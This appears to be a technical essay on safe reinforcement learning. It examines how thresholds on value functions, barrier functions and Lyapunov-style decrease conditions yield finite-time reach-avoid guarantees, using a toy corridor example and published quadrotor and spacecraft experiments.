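# Finite-time reach-avoid guarantees in safe reinforcement learning from barrier-style value functions

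## Reaching a goal and avoiding failure in limited time

A reach-avoid problem asks an agent to reach a set of goal states without first entering a set of unsafe states. Neither requirement is of much use without the other. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) points out that a robot can usually stay safe by never moving, and can reach its destination more easily if it is allowed to hit things on the way. A finite-time guarantee also requires the agent to succeed within N steps, called the horizon. The reach-avoid set consists of the starting states from which the agent succeeds. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) puts runtime safety monitoring first among the set's practical uses.

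Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to improve a numerical score. Safe reinforcement learning tries to guarantee how the trained agent will behave, which is hard because its controller is usually a neural network that people can't interpret. Some researchers try to derive the guarantee from the value function, which training already produces and which predicts the total future penalty from each state. If that prediction is low exactly in the states from which the agent will succeed and high exactly in those from which it will fail, an operator can decide whether to run the robot by checking the value at its starting state.

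Du, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robot Control using Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions*, tried this on a Crazyflie 2.0, a very small quadrotor, flying in a vertical plane. The quadrotor's state consists of its horizontal position, height and two velocities. The controller chooses two desired velocities, each at most 0.25 metres per second. Two rectangular obstacles and everything below a height of 0.2 metres are unsafe, and the goal is a disc of radius 0.3 metres. An episode lasts at most 200 steps of 0.1 seconds, or 20 seconds. At full speed the quadrotor could cover 5 metres along each axis in that time. The space is 3 metres wide and 1.8 metres high, so there is time to detour around an obstacle but not to wait long in front of one.

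### States, costs and values

A *state* is everything about the system that affects what happens next, here the quadrotor's four numbers. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. In a deterministic system, the current state and action determine the next state exactly. In a random system, they determine only the probabilities of each possible next state. Each step has a *cost*, for which Du and colleagues use a distance to the target in which horizontal error counts double.

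The *value function* V adds up the costs to come from a state s under one given policy:

V(s) = E( c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + γ³c₃ + … )

Here c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs of successive steps from s, and E is the average over the randomness. The *discount factor* γ is a number below 1 that makes later costs count for less and keeps the infinite sum finite. Low values are good, though much of the literature uses rewards instead of costs, so that high values are good. The value of a state also equals the cost of the present step plus γ times the average value of the next state. Training uses this recursion to fit a neural network, the *critic*, to V. Because the critic is an estimate, a theorem about V applies to it only as far as the two agree.

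A set is *absorbing* if the system never leaves it after entering. Real quadrotors don't stop moving when they reach the goal, so Du and colleagues make the goal and the unsafe set absorbing in the training data. They relabel each recorded step from a goal or unsafe state so that it leads back to the same state. The relabeled step has cost 0 in a goal state and a large cost C, the *terminal cost*, in an unsafe state. They set C to 2000 and γ to 0.999. A *level set* of V contains all the states that share one value of V, and the safety threshold ĉ defines one such set.

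Some states are safe themselves but lead to unsafe ones. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives the example of a vehicle that will hit the obstacle ahead even with the brakes fully on. Such a state is *irrecoverable* under every policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses the word in the same strict sense and also assumes that the crash comes within a fixed number of steps, whatever the agent does, so that a planner that looks that far ahead can detect it. Du and colleagues use a weaker sense, in which a state is irrecoverable if the current controller will crash from it, even though a better controller might not. The weaker sense is the natural one for value functions, since V describes one policy.

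However, their formula doesn't quite match their prose. In the prose, an irrecoverable state "inevitably" leads to an unsafe one, while the formula requires only a nonzero probability of being in an unsafe state at some later time. The two definitions agree in a deterministic system, but their controller adds Gaussian noise to its actions, and with noise the formula could classify many flyable states as irrecoverable.

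### A corridor with a goal and a pit

All this is easy to compute in a much smaller system of eleven cells in a row, numbered 0 to 10. Cell 0 is the goal and cell 10 is a pit, and both are absorbing. The policy moves the agent one cell left from cells 1 to 7. From cells 8 and 9, the agent slides one cell right whatever it does. The cost per step is 0 in the goal, C in the pit and 1 everywhere else, with γ = 0.9.

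Starting from cell 3, the agent receives discounted penalties of 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and none afterwards, so V(3) = 2.71. In the pit it receives a penalty of C at every step forever, and the discounted sum is C/(1 − 0.9) = 10C. Cells 8 and 9 are irrecoverable under every policy. Cell 7 is recoverable under this policy but would be irrecoverable under a policy that stepped right from it.

Whether a start counts as a success depends on the horizon:

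| Horizon N | Reaches the goal | Reaches the pit | Reaches neither within N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1 | 9–10 | 2–8 |
| 2 | 0–2 | 8–10 | 3–7 |
| 5 | 0–5 | 8–10 | 6–7 |
| 7 | 0–7 | 8–10 | none |

Saying that every state either succeeds or fails within N steps amounts to saying that the last column is empty. Here it becomes empty at N = 7, but under another policy it may never become empty. If the policy changes only in cell 4, so that the agent steps right, the agent moves back and forth between cells 4 and 5 forever. Starting from any of cells 4 to 7, it then never falls into the pit or reaches home.

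### What Lyapunov and barrier functions prove

A *Lyapunov function* is used to prove that a system reaches its target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system moves, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. In discrete time, the usual condition is that each step lowers the function by at least some amount that depends on the remaining distance to the target and is positive until that distance is zero. In the corridor, the cell number works for cells 0 to 7, since it drops by one at every step until it reaches zero. If the function is only guaranteed never to rise, the agent may circle at one level indefinitely, so a proof of arrival needs a further argument. Even if the function falls at every step, the decreases may shrink so fast near the target that the agent keeps getting closer without arriving, so meeting a deadline requires a minimum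 decrease per step. A Lyapunov function also does not account for obstacles, so it can fall steadily along a trajectory that hits a wall.

A *barrier function* h proves safety, where the safe states are those with h ≤ 0. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) gives the discrete-time condition as h(next state) ≤ (1 − η)·h(present state), for some η between 0 and 1. If h is zero or negative now, the condition keeps it zero or negative at every later step, so an agent that starts in a safe state stays in safe states. In the corridor, h = (cell number − 7) satisfies the condition everywhere in cells 0 to 7. The function h = (cell number − 9), which marks every cell short of the pit as safe, fails because h is 0 in cell 9 and 1 after the slide. A barrier function must therefore be positive in the irrecoverable states as well as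 in the pit, and most of the work is finding where those states begin. A policy that stands still in cells 1 to 7 also satisfies the condition, so a barrier function doesn't prove that the agent will reach its goal.

Lyapunov and barrier functions are both older than their use in learning. Kushwaha and Biron's review traces the first Lyapunov functions in reinforcement learning to 2002, when Perkins and Barto used them to design several controllers for a pendulum. The agent learned only when to switch between the controllers, and any switching rule was safe. Barrier functions came from optimization, where they were added to a cost to keep solutions out of undesirable regions. The earliest work with them in the review's tables dates from 2019. A method from that year by Cheng and colleagues corrects the agent's proposed action whenever it would break the barrier condition. Combinations of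 the two became common only after 2020, and Du and colleagues' work with a quadrotor is one example.

### What a guarantee may promise

"The agent reaches the goal safely" can mean different things, and papers in this field do not always specify which one they prove.

Definitions of reach-avoid success differ in whether they set a deadline. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as a success if the agent reaches the target at any finite time, however late, and meets no unsafe state up to then. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) fixes the horizon in advance and requires arrival within it. In control theory, Kushwaha and Biron distinguish three kinds of convergence. Under asymptotic convergence, the system approaches its target but may never reach it. Finite-time convergence bounds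 the arrival time, but the bound depends on the starting state, while fixed-time convergence gives one bound for all starting states. In the corridor, "cell k takes k steps" is a finite-time statement, and "no cell from 1 to 7 takes more than seven steps" is a fixed-time one.

Guarantees also differ in how they treat chance. A *sure* guarantee holds on every possible run, an *almost sure* one holds with probability 1, and a probabilistic one holds with probability at least p. The difference between sure and almost sure matters when there is a deadline. Suppose the corridor floor is sticky and holds the agent in place with probability one half at each step. From cell 1, the agent reaches the goal within N steps with probability 1 − 0.5ᴺ, which is about 0.999 for N = 10. It almost surely arrives eventually, but no N makes arrival certain, because the floor may hold the agent in place for all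 N steps. With this kind of noise, arrival within N steps can't be guaranteed with probability 1, so a finite-time guarantee has to specify a p below 1.

Guarantees most often turn out weaker than they sound because of the choice of starting states. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) distinguishes a policy that is safe from one given state from a policy that is safe, with probability 1, from a state drawn at random. Pan and colleagues collect every state from which a policy succeeds with probability at least p, so a guarantee for that set applies to each state in it. An average success rate over starting states does not guarantee that rate from any particular state. In the original corridor, an agent that is equally likely to start in any of cells 1 to 9 reaches the goal 78% of the time, but it always succeeds from seven of those cells and always falls into the pit from the other two.

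Averages can also be taken over outcomes, as in Du and colleagues' formal definition of reaching the goal, which requires the *expected* distance to the goal to be at most δ from some time on. With their tolerance of 0.3 metres, a controller that ended nine flights in ten exactly on target and left the tenth hovering 2 metres away would meet the definition, because the mean distance is 0.2 metres.

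### Why a limit on expected cost is not enough

Most safe reinforcement learning instead uses a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximizes a reward but must keep the expected discounted sum of a safety cost below a limit ξ. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) attribute the framework's popularity to its convenience, since the safety cost has the same mathematical form as the reward and an algorithm can combine the two into one objective with a multiplier.

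Such a limit doesn't by itself deliver any of the guarantees above. In the corridor with random starts in cells 1 to 9, if falling into the pit has a safety cost of 1, the policy's expected cost before discounting is 2/9, or about 0.22. The policy therefore satisfies a limit of 0.25, even though failure is certain from cells 8 and 9. A policy that stands still in cells 1 to 7 has the same expected cost, so the constraint doesn't favour reaching the goal at all, let alone on time. Any incentive to do so has to come from the reward, which doesn't guarantee that the policy will.

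Even when the start is fixed and only safety matters, the expected sum combines how often the agent fails with how long each failure lasts. One robot might clip an obstacle for one step in every episode, while another crashes in one episode out of twenty and then stays in the unsafe set for twenty steps. Both average one unsafe step per episode, but the first fails with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.05.

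The probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to replace a limit on the probability with a stricter limit on the expected sum. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the sum, without discounting, and the limit is 0.05, the chance of any violation in the episode is at most 5%. This limit can be too strict, because the robot that crashes once in twenty episodes meets the 5% requirement but has twenty times the permitted sum. Discounting can make the limit too loose. With γ = 0.9, a single unsafe step at time 20 adds only about 0.12 to the sum, so a discounted limit of 0.05 allows a 41% chance of such a step.

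Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also conclude, more generally, that a well-chosen cumulative cost can imply a probabilistic constraint but is not equivalent to one. Their method constrains the probability directly, and they have used it to fly a Crazyflie between waypoints. I'd say this improvement is necessary for anyone who cares about the chance of a crash. However, the probability they constrain is still averaged over randomly drawn starting states.

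Hsu and colleagues hold that a sum of costs over time is the wrong kind of objective for requirements like "reach this before touching that", because these concern the order of events and a sum does not preserve that order. They replace the sum with minima and maxima. Du and colleagues keep the sum but choose the costs so that it reflects the order. Both the goal and the unsafe set are absorbing, so whichever set the agent enters first determines every cost from then on. The terminal cost C must then be large enough that even the slowest success has a lower total cost than any failure.

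## How a threshold on the value function separates success from failure

Suppose a fixed policy in a deterministic system leads from every starting state to either the goal or the unsafe set within N steps. Du and colleagues prove a lemma on how large C must then be for a threshold ĉ to separate the successes from the failures, and they base their training method on it.

### The terminal-cost lemma

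Let c_max be the largest cost of a step outside the unsafe set, and suppose that no cost is negative. An agent that reaches the goal within N steps pays at most c_max at each of steps 0 to N − 1, so

V(s) ≤ c_max(1 + γ + … + γᴺ⁻¹) = c_max(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ).

An agent that enters the unsafe set within N steps pays C at step N and at every step after it. Even if everything before step N were free,

V(s) ≥ C(γᴺ + γᴺ⁺¹ + …) = Cγᴺ/(1 − γ).

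The lower bound for failures exceeds the upper bound for successes when

C > c_max(1 − γᴺ)/γᴺ.

This inequality ensures that some threshold works, but not that a threshold picked in advance will. In their proof, Du and colleagues choose ĉ above the bound for successes and then require C ≥ (1 − γ)ĉ/γᴺ, so a higher threshold needs a larger C. Their statement of the lemma omits this requirement on C.

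In the corridor, γ = 0.9 and every cell leads to success or failure within N = 7 steps. The highest value among the successful cells is V(7) = 5.217. The failing cells have values V(8) = 1.9 + 8.1C, V(9) = 1 + 9C and V(10) = 10C, which all exceed 5.217 when C > 0.522. The lemma requires C > 1.09, about twice as much, because it allows for a failure that takes seven steps with zero cost along the way. In the corridor, failure takes at most two steps, each with a cost of 1. If successes take at most N steps and failures at most K, the same argument requires only C > c_max(1 − γᴺ)/γᴷ, which is 0.644 here.

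The quadrotor's cost per step is highest, at about 4.21, in the corner of the flight space farthest from the target. With γ = 0.999 and N = 200, the total discounted cost of a success is therefore at most 763, and the lemma requires C to be above 0.93. Du and colleagues set C to 2000, which puts the total for every failure above 1.6 million. Their threshold, also 2000, is well within the gap between these two bounds.

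That calculation assumes that the quadrotor incurs C at every step after the crash, as Du and colleagues specify in their description of the method. In their appendix on the experiment, however, the episode ends at the crash with a cost of 2000. If the quadrotor incurs C only once, the cost of a failure is at least γᴺC instead of γᴺC/(1 − γ), so the lower bound on C rises by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), here a thousand, to 932. The chosen value of 2000 is still large enough, but the guaranteed gap runs only from 763 to 1637, below the threshold of 2000.

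An unsafe state would then have a value of exactly 2000. If the quadrotor crashes a few steps after leaving a state and its running costs before the crash average less than 2, that state would have a lower value, and the threshold would wrongly classify it as safe. This would happen on a short flight into the obstacle from half a metre beside the target. A threshold of 1000 would avoid this error.

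The lemma also assumes that every state either succeeds or fails in time. The corridor agent that moves back and forth between cells 4 and 5 does neither. It incurs a cost of 1 per step forever, so its value is 10. With C = 2, the failing cells have values of 18.1 or more, so a threshold of 12 would separate them from the successes but would also accept this agent, which never reaches the goal. Lowering the threshold helps in the corridor, where every step outside the goal has the same cost, but it doesn't help much when the cost is a distance. A quadrotor that hovers forever 0.31 metres above the target, just outside the goal disc, incurs a cost of 0.31 per step and has a value of 310, which is lower than the bound for many successful flights. A low value therefore proves arrival only if another condition already rules out waiting outside the goal forever.

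### The price of a long horizon

Dividing the lemma's condition by c_max gives C/c_max > γ⁻ᴺ − 1, which grows exponentially with the horizon:

| Horizon N | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.87 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 100 | about 38,000 | 1.73 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | about 6 × 10⁴⁵ | about 23,000 | 1.72 |

Discounting causes the growth. At γ = 0.99, a cost that arrives after 1,000 steps counts for about 1/23,000 of its size, so the cost of a crash must be about 23,000 times larger to have the same effect on the value of the starting state. Choosing γ so that 1/(1 − γ) is about N avoids this by keeping the required C below twice c_max.

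A very large C is safe in theory but makes learning harder. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, varied the penalty for stepping into lava in a small gridworld and found that large penalties lengthened training, while small ones led to policies that failed more often. Thomas, Luo and Ma, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, found the same trade-off on simulated robots, which committed fewer safety violations with a larger C but learned the task more slowly.

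### A threshold for safety alone

*Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) drops the goal and keeps only the unsafe set. It uses rewards, so high values are good here. The agent receives 1 for each step that ends outside the unsafe set and 0 for a step into it, which ends the episode. The theorems concern V*, the value function of the best possible policy, so a state counts as irrecoverable only if no policy can avoid failure from it. They assume a single number H such that failure comes within H steps from any irrecoverable state.

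From a recoverable state, the best policy collects 1 at every step forever, and V* = 1/(1 − γ). From an irrecoverable state it collects at most H rewards, so V* ≤ (1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ). (The last step earns nothing, so the true maximum is H − 1 rewards. The slip makes the bound slightly loose and does no harm.) Any threshold R that satisfies

(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ) < R ≤ 1/(1 − γ)

therefore separates the two kinds of state.

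Tan and colleagues also prove, in their first theorem, that h = V* − R is a *control barrier function*. This kind of barrier function doesn't assume a fixed policy, so it requires only that some action in each safe state meets the barrier condition. In their sign convention, safe states have h ≥ 0, and the condition is h(next state) ≥ (1 − α)·h(present state) for some α in (0, 1]. The choice of R makes h negative in unsafe and irrecoverable states. From any other state, some action leads to another recoverable state with the same V*, so h doesn't fall and the condition holds.

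This is nearly the terminal-cost argument. The amount by which V* falls short of 1/(1 − γ) is the discounted sum of the rewards that the agent loses by failing, which equals the cost it would incur if C were 1 and every other cost were 0. With no running costs to outweigh, any positive penalty is enough, and a long horizon no longer requires a huge one. But the gap between safe and doomed states still shrinks in proportion to γᴴ, and V* no longer reflects whether the agent can reach the goal. In the corridor, cells 0 to 7 all have V* = 10, which the agent can earn by standing still.

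Training produces a critic V, not V*. The second theorem covers this case, on the assumption that V differs from V* by less than ε in every state. The error can raise a doomed state by ε and lower a safe one by ε, so the gap must be wider than 2ε, which means ε < γᴴ/(2(1 − γ)). The threshold must keep a distance of ε from both ends of its former range. The error can also make h appear to fall by up to 2ε between two safe states, and since h is at most 1/(1 − γ) + ε − R, the theorem requires

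α ≥ 2ε/(1/(1 − γ) + ε − R).

Tan and colleagues illustrate how permissive this condition is with γ = 0.99 and H = 10. They report that an error of about 47 is acceptable on a scale from 0 to 100, but this figure is wrong. Their example uses 1 − γᴴ where the theorem has γᴴ, and even that formula would give 4.8. The theorem requires ε to be below about 45.2. With ε = 47, no R would work, because it would have to be both above 56.6 and at most 53.

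A limit of 45 instead of 47 would hardly matter in practice, but neither number applies to the experiments, which use R = 50 and α = 0.1. With these settings, the condition on α is 2ε ≤ 0.1(50 + ε), so ε can be at most about 2.6. The limit is this strict mostly because α is small, which restricts how quickly h may fall towards zero. Keeping h from becoming negative requires only α = 1, and with R = 50 the error could then be as large as about 40. For either α, the limit applies to the largest error at any state, so a small average error on sampled states doesn't show that the condition holds.

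Tan and colleagues also note that the user does not have to specify H, because choosing R sets it implicitly. With an exact value function and γ = 0.99, a threshold of R = 50 classifies irrecoverable states as unsafe if the crash comes within 68 steps. An irrecoverable state from which the agent can delay the crash for 200 steps has a value of about 87, so it is wrongly classified as safe.

### How large a penalty makes the best policy safe

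Du and colleagues' lemma classifies states under a fixed policy. During training, however, the policy depends on C, and if C is too small, failing may minimize the agent's cost. Suppose the corridor agent can step in either direction from any of cells 1 to 7. From cell 7, walking home has a cost of 5.217, while walking into the pit has a cost of 2.71 + 7.29C. If C is below 0.344, the pit has the lower cost, so an agent that minimizes cost will walk into it.

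Thomas and colleagues derive a penalty that rules this out in deterministic systems. The agent receives between r_min and r_max per step, and −C per step in the unsafe set. As before, H bounds the number of steps from an irrecoverable state to failure. An action that leads to an irrecoverable state earns at most r_max for H steps and −C ever after. An action that keeps the agent recoverable can always earn at least r_min forever. Comparing the two sums gives

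C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

For costs between 0 and c_max, this becomes C > c_max/γᴴ. The terminal-cost lemma's threshold for the same horizon is lower by c_max. The difference arises because Thomas and colleagues' setting has no goal, so a safe agent may incur c_max at every step forever, whereas Du and colleagues' successful agent stops incurring costs after N steps.

The proof has an off-by-one error. By assumption, the H steps start in the irrecoverable state, but the agent needs one more step to get there, so the exponent should be H + 1 in the worst case. With H = 10, γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, this raises the required C from 0.106 to 0.117, an increase small enough to be covered if an engineer leaves a margin.

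Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, answer the same question more generally, with the penalty p charged once, on failure. They call the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever the *viability kernel*. A value function is *safe*, in their terms, if every policy that is optimal for it stays in the viability kernel and is also the best of all the policies that do. They prove that a finite penalty always achieves this if failure comes within T steps from everywhere outside the kernel. In discrete time, any p above the following value is enough:

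p* = [ r_out(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (r_leave − r_stay)/γ − V_min ] / γᵀ

Here r_out is the largest reward outside the kernel, r_leave is the largest reward for an action that doesn't lead into the kernel, r_stay is the smallest reward for an action that does, and V_min is the lowest value inside the kernel under the best safe policy. For costs between 0 and c_max, p* is at most c_max/((1 − γ)γᵀ⁺¹). This bound agrees with Thomas and colleagues' condition once the exponent is corrected and the per-step penalty is converted to a one-time penalty.

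A penalty larger than p* never makes the optimal policy worse at its task, since an agent that stays in the kernel never incurs it. But p* can be very large. Massiani and colleagues solve a continuous-time example exactly, in which a robot loses 1 per unit of time on a shelf until it reaches the far end, and gains 1 per unit of time while falling off. With their settings, p* is about 4.4 for a fall lasting 1 unit of time, 295 for 5 units and 44,000 for 10. They conclude that when one state from which failure is unavoidable leads to another, it's better to penalize the earlier one.

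The assumption that failure comes within a fixed time T is also more restrictive than it looks. If a pole leans just past the largest angle from which its motor can right it, it begins to fall very slowly. The closer it starts to that angle, the longer it takes to fall, so no single T covers all such states. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption conflicts with such smooth continuous-time models, but argue that these models often predict long delays before failure that real systems don't show. The same objection applies to the bound H when time is discrete but the states are continuous.

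Their second example shows how narrow the gap for a threshold can be. A simplified satellite fires a radial thruster to avoid both crashing and drifting out of radio range. They computed its value functions on a grid of 401 by 301 states with γ = 0.6, for several rewards. High values are again good:

| Reward | Penalty needed | Thresholds that recover the viability kernel |
|---|---|---|
| None | any above 0 | −0.0054 to 0 |
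| 1 at the target orbit only | any above 0 | −0.0054 to 0 |
| 1 near the target radius, at any speed | 111 | −0.004 to 0 |
| −1 at high speed, and a charge for thrust | 136 | −4.54 to −4.53 |

The third reward gives the satellite credit for passing through the right place too fast to stay there, so some states from which failure is inevitable have high values until the penalty is over a hundred times the reward. The fourth reward gives some safe states low values. With that reward and a penalty of 136, the usable thresholds span only 0.01, and their location would be hard to guess.

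In the first three cases, an engineer could use a threshold of 0. But a critic with an error of 0.01 could misclassify states where failure is unavoidable, because at γ = 0.6 a penalty of 1 shrinks to about 0.006 in ten steps. A penalty well above the minimum moves the values of these states further from the threshold but makes training harder.

A stricter threshold doesn't always solve the problem. With the fourth reward, a threshold of 0 selects only part of the viability kernel. These states are all recoverable, so the threshold is still a valid test of starting states. But the satellite may be unable to stay within this set, and a controller that tries to keep it there can run out of permitted actions.

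### An infinite penalty

*Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) makes the penalty infinite, so there is no need to choose its size. Because an infinite penalty multiplied by a probability of zero has no definite value, the paper defines a policy's value as the limit of its penalized value as the penalty grows. This limit splits into the ordinary discounted reward and a *barrier value* that is either 0 or −∞. In the corridor, the barrier value is 0 in cells 0 to 7 and −∞ in cells 8 to 10. Any finite number separates the two groups, whatever the horizon, the discount factor or the running costs.

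Learning the barrier value is simple when the states and actions are few enough to list. Every state-action pair starts at 0. One observed violation permanently sets a pair to −∞, and a pair that leads to a state with no permitted actions left also becomes −∞. Castellano and colleagues tested this on a small maze in which bumping into a wall counts as a violation, with 1,000 training runs for each method. Their agent learned the route about as fast as standard Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. Its violations levelled off, while the Q-learning agent's kept accumulating.

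The standard agent also received a reward of −∞ for hitting a wall, so the penalty can't explain the difference. It kept hitting walls because it sometimes explored at random, while Castellano and colleagues' agent removed forbidden actions from its choices. During training, a barrier value of 0 means only that the agent has not yet seen a violation follow, so the estimate can make unsafe behavior look safe until training has covered the dangerous states. A neural critic trained to minimize squared error also can't fit an infinite target.

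In a random system, the barrier value is 0 exactly when the probability of a violation is 0. A one-in-a-million risk of a crash and a certain crash both give −∞. Many physical systems have some small risk in every state, so the infinite penalty rules out every state.

### What the threshold means when transitions are random

Tuning a finite penalty C cannot always produce a policy with an acceptable level of risk, say 10%. Massiani and colleagues show this with an agent that has one safe action and one that gains a reward but leads to failure. The best policy within the permitted risk takes the risky action 10% of the time. However, the agent always takes the risky action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, both actions are equally good, so taking the risky action with any probability from 0 to 1 is optimal, not just 10%.

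Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension of their result to random systems, which has the same problem. They call an action irrecoverable if the agent will fail with probability at least p however well it acts afterwards, and assume that failure then comes within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula for C divides by qγᴴ − p, but they also note that q can't exceed p, so the denominator is negative and dividing by it reverses the inequality. If any positive reward is available, no positive C meets the corrected condition. A safe action may still lead to failure with probability just under p, and the failure may come at once, so raising C can lower that action's value more than the value of the irrecoverable action it is supposed to beat.

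A finite penalty can still make the agent *minimize* its probability of failure. Nangue Tasse and colleagues derive such a penalty for undiscounted tasks, equal to (r_max − r_min)·D/κ when that exceeds −r_min. D is the longest expected task duration under any policy that is certain to end the task, and κ measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of avoiding failure. κ is 1 in a deterministic task and approaches 0 as outcomes become more random, so the required penalty grows without limit.

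They also claim too strongly that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, whatever the task's rewards. In the corridor without discounting, D is 9 and κ is 1, so their formula gives a penalty of 9. From cell 7, walking home has a return of −7 and walking into the pit has a return of −2 minus the penalty, so going home is better with any penalty above 5.

For a policy that is already fixed, a threshold on V still gives information about risk. Suppose again that no cost is negative and that the agent pays C at every step in the unsafe set. Each run that enters the set within N steps has a total cost of at least Cγᴺ/(1 − γ), and every other run costs at least 0. The average V is therefore at least the probability of entry times Cγᴺ/(1 − γ), and

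P(unsafe within N steps) ≤ V(1 − γ)/(Cγᴺ).

Suppose the corridor agent slips from cell 7 to cell 8 with probability 0.1 and otherwise walks home. With C = 2, V(7) is 6.42, and for N = 3 the bound is 0.44, well above the true risk of 0.1. Most of the 6.42 comes from ordinary steps, but the bound treats it as if it came from crashes. With C = 100, crashes account for most of the value, and the bound falls to 0.107. A large C therefore makes the threshold more informative as well as making the separation possible.

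For the quadrotor settings, with ĉ = C = 2000, γ = 0.999 and N = 200, a value below the threshold limits the risk of a crash within the episode to 0.12%. This bound holds only if the quadrotor incurs C at every step after a crash. If it incurs C only once, the factor 1 − γ drops out and the bound becomes 1/0.82, which is greater than 1 and therefore uninformative. Both bounds assume the exact value function.

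A value above the threshold of 2000 is only weak evidence of failure. The quadrotor's total penalty is at most 763 if it reaches the goal safely within 200 steps, and at most 2 million otherwise, so a 0.06% chance of not succeeding can be enough to bring the value to 2000. In a random system, states below the threshold therefore have less than a 0.12% risk of a crash, while states above it have more than a 0.06% risk of not reaching the goal in time. A state that the threshold rejects may still succeed on nearly every run.

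Many safe reinforcement learning methods use a separate *safety critic* for this purpose. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) defines it as an estimate of the discounted probability of failure, which is equivalent to a value function for a signal that is 1 once, on failure, and 0 otherwise. By the same argument, the probability of failure within N steps is at most the critic's value divided by γᴺ.

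Thomas and colleagues tuned critics of this kind for the methods they compared with their own. For a simulated hopping robot, they chose a discount factor of 0.6 and a risk threshold of 0.3. Even with an exact critic, a value of 0.3 guarantees only that the risk of falling is at most 50% within one step and 83% within two. For three or more steps, the bound exceeds 100%.

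## How a decrease condition bounds the time of arrival

The threshold arguments above assume that every state succeeds or fails within N steps. A decrease condition can prove this. If a function has a lower bound and falls by at least a fixed amount at every step before the goal, the agent must reach the goal before the function would fall below that bound.

### The reach-while-avoid certificate

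Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, give the conditions for a deterministic system. A function V, which need not be a value function, is a *reach-while-avoid certificate* if some numbers α > β and ε > 0 satisfy the following:

- V(x) ≤ β in every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ α in every unsafe state.
- V(x) − V(next state) ≥ ε in every state outside the goal where V(x) ≤ β.

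The triple (α, β, ε) is the certificate's *witness*, and β does the job of the threshold ĉ.

Suppose the agent starts outside the goal in a state x₀ with V(x₀) ≤ β. By the decrease condition, V(x₁) ≤ V(x₀) − ε. This is still below β, so the condition applies again at x₁ unless x₁ is in the goal. Repeating the step gives

V(x_t) ≤ V(x₀) − tε

for every t up to and including the step of arrival. All these values are below α, so the agent has not entered the unsafe set. Now let inf V be the greatest lower bound of V. If the agent first reaches the goal at step T, then inf V ≤ V(x_T) ≤ V(x₀) − Tε, and therefore

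T ≤ (V(x₀) − inf V)/ε.

An agent that never arrived would eventually have a value below inf V, which is impossible.

In the corridor, the cell number is a certificate with β = 7, α = 10 and ε = 1, and the bound on the time of arrival from cell k is exactly k steps. Cells 8 and 9 have values above β because they are irrecoverable, and a certificate, like a barrier function, must exclude irrecoverable states.

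A certificate exists whenever the agent reaches the goal within N steps from every starting state. Let V be the number of steps to the goal in states from which the agent succeeds within N steps, and N + 1 in all other states. This V satisfies the conditions with β = N, α = N + 1 and ε = 1.

The proof fails if V has no lower bound. Suppose an agent in an endless corridor without a pit walks right forever, away from the goal in cell 0. If V is minus the cell number, it falls by 1 at every step and satisfies all three conditions, but the agent never arrives. Mandal and colleagues note that a function computed in floating-point arithmetic always has a lower bound. That is enough to prove arrival, but the deadline may be too late to be useful. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, so V might fall that many times before the agent arrives.

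Mandal and colleagues' own certificates also have very loose deadlines. They certified a neural controller that docks one simulated spacecraft with another, using β = 1, ε = 10⁻⁷ and a value of −10 in the goal, which gives a deadline of at least 110 million steps. In simulations before the certificate training, networks with at least 16 neurons per layer docked in 50 to 59 steps on average. They trained for a decrease of 10⁻⁴ at the sampled states, which would shorten the deadline to about 110,000 steps, but they formally verified only the decrease of 10⁻⁷. They wanted to prove eventual arrival, for which any positive ε is enough, but a useful deadline requires ε to be large relative to the range of V.

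Their lemma is also slightly too strong. It states that an infinite trajectory never passes through an unsafe state, but the decrease condition exempts goal states, so the proof covers the trajectory only until it reaches the goal. If the goal cell of the corridor led straight into the pit, the cell number would still satisfy all three conditions. The lemma is correct if the trajectory ends at the goal or if the goal is absorbing.

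When one certificate can't cover all the starting states, Mandal and colleagues chain several controllers, each steering the spacecraft into the region covered by the next controller's certificate. The overall deadline is then the sum of the deadlines for each stage.

### Falling by a fraction instead of a constant

Many Lyapunov conditions ask V to fall by a fraction λ of its present value, with V ≥ 0:

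V(next state) ≤ (1 − λ)V(present state).

After t steps, V is at most (1 − λ)ᵗV(x₀). If the goal contains every state with V ≤ ℓ, for some positive level ℓ, the agent arrives after at most

ln(V(x₀)/ℓ) / (−ln(1 − λ))

steps, rounded up. Suppose a robot covers a tenth of the remaining distance at each step and starts 3 metres from the target. It is within 0.3 metres after 22 steps, within 3 centimetres after 44 and within 3 millimetres after 66. Each further factor of ten takes about 22 more steps, and the robot never reaches the exact target. A proportional fall therefore gives a deadline for a disc around the target but not for a single point.

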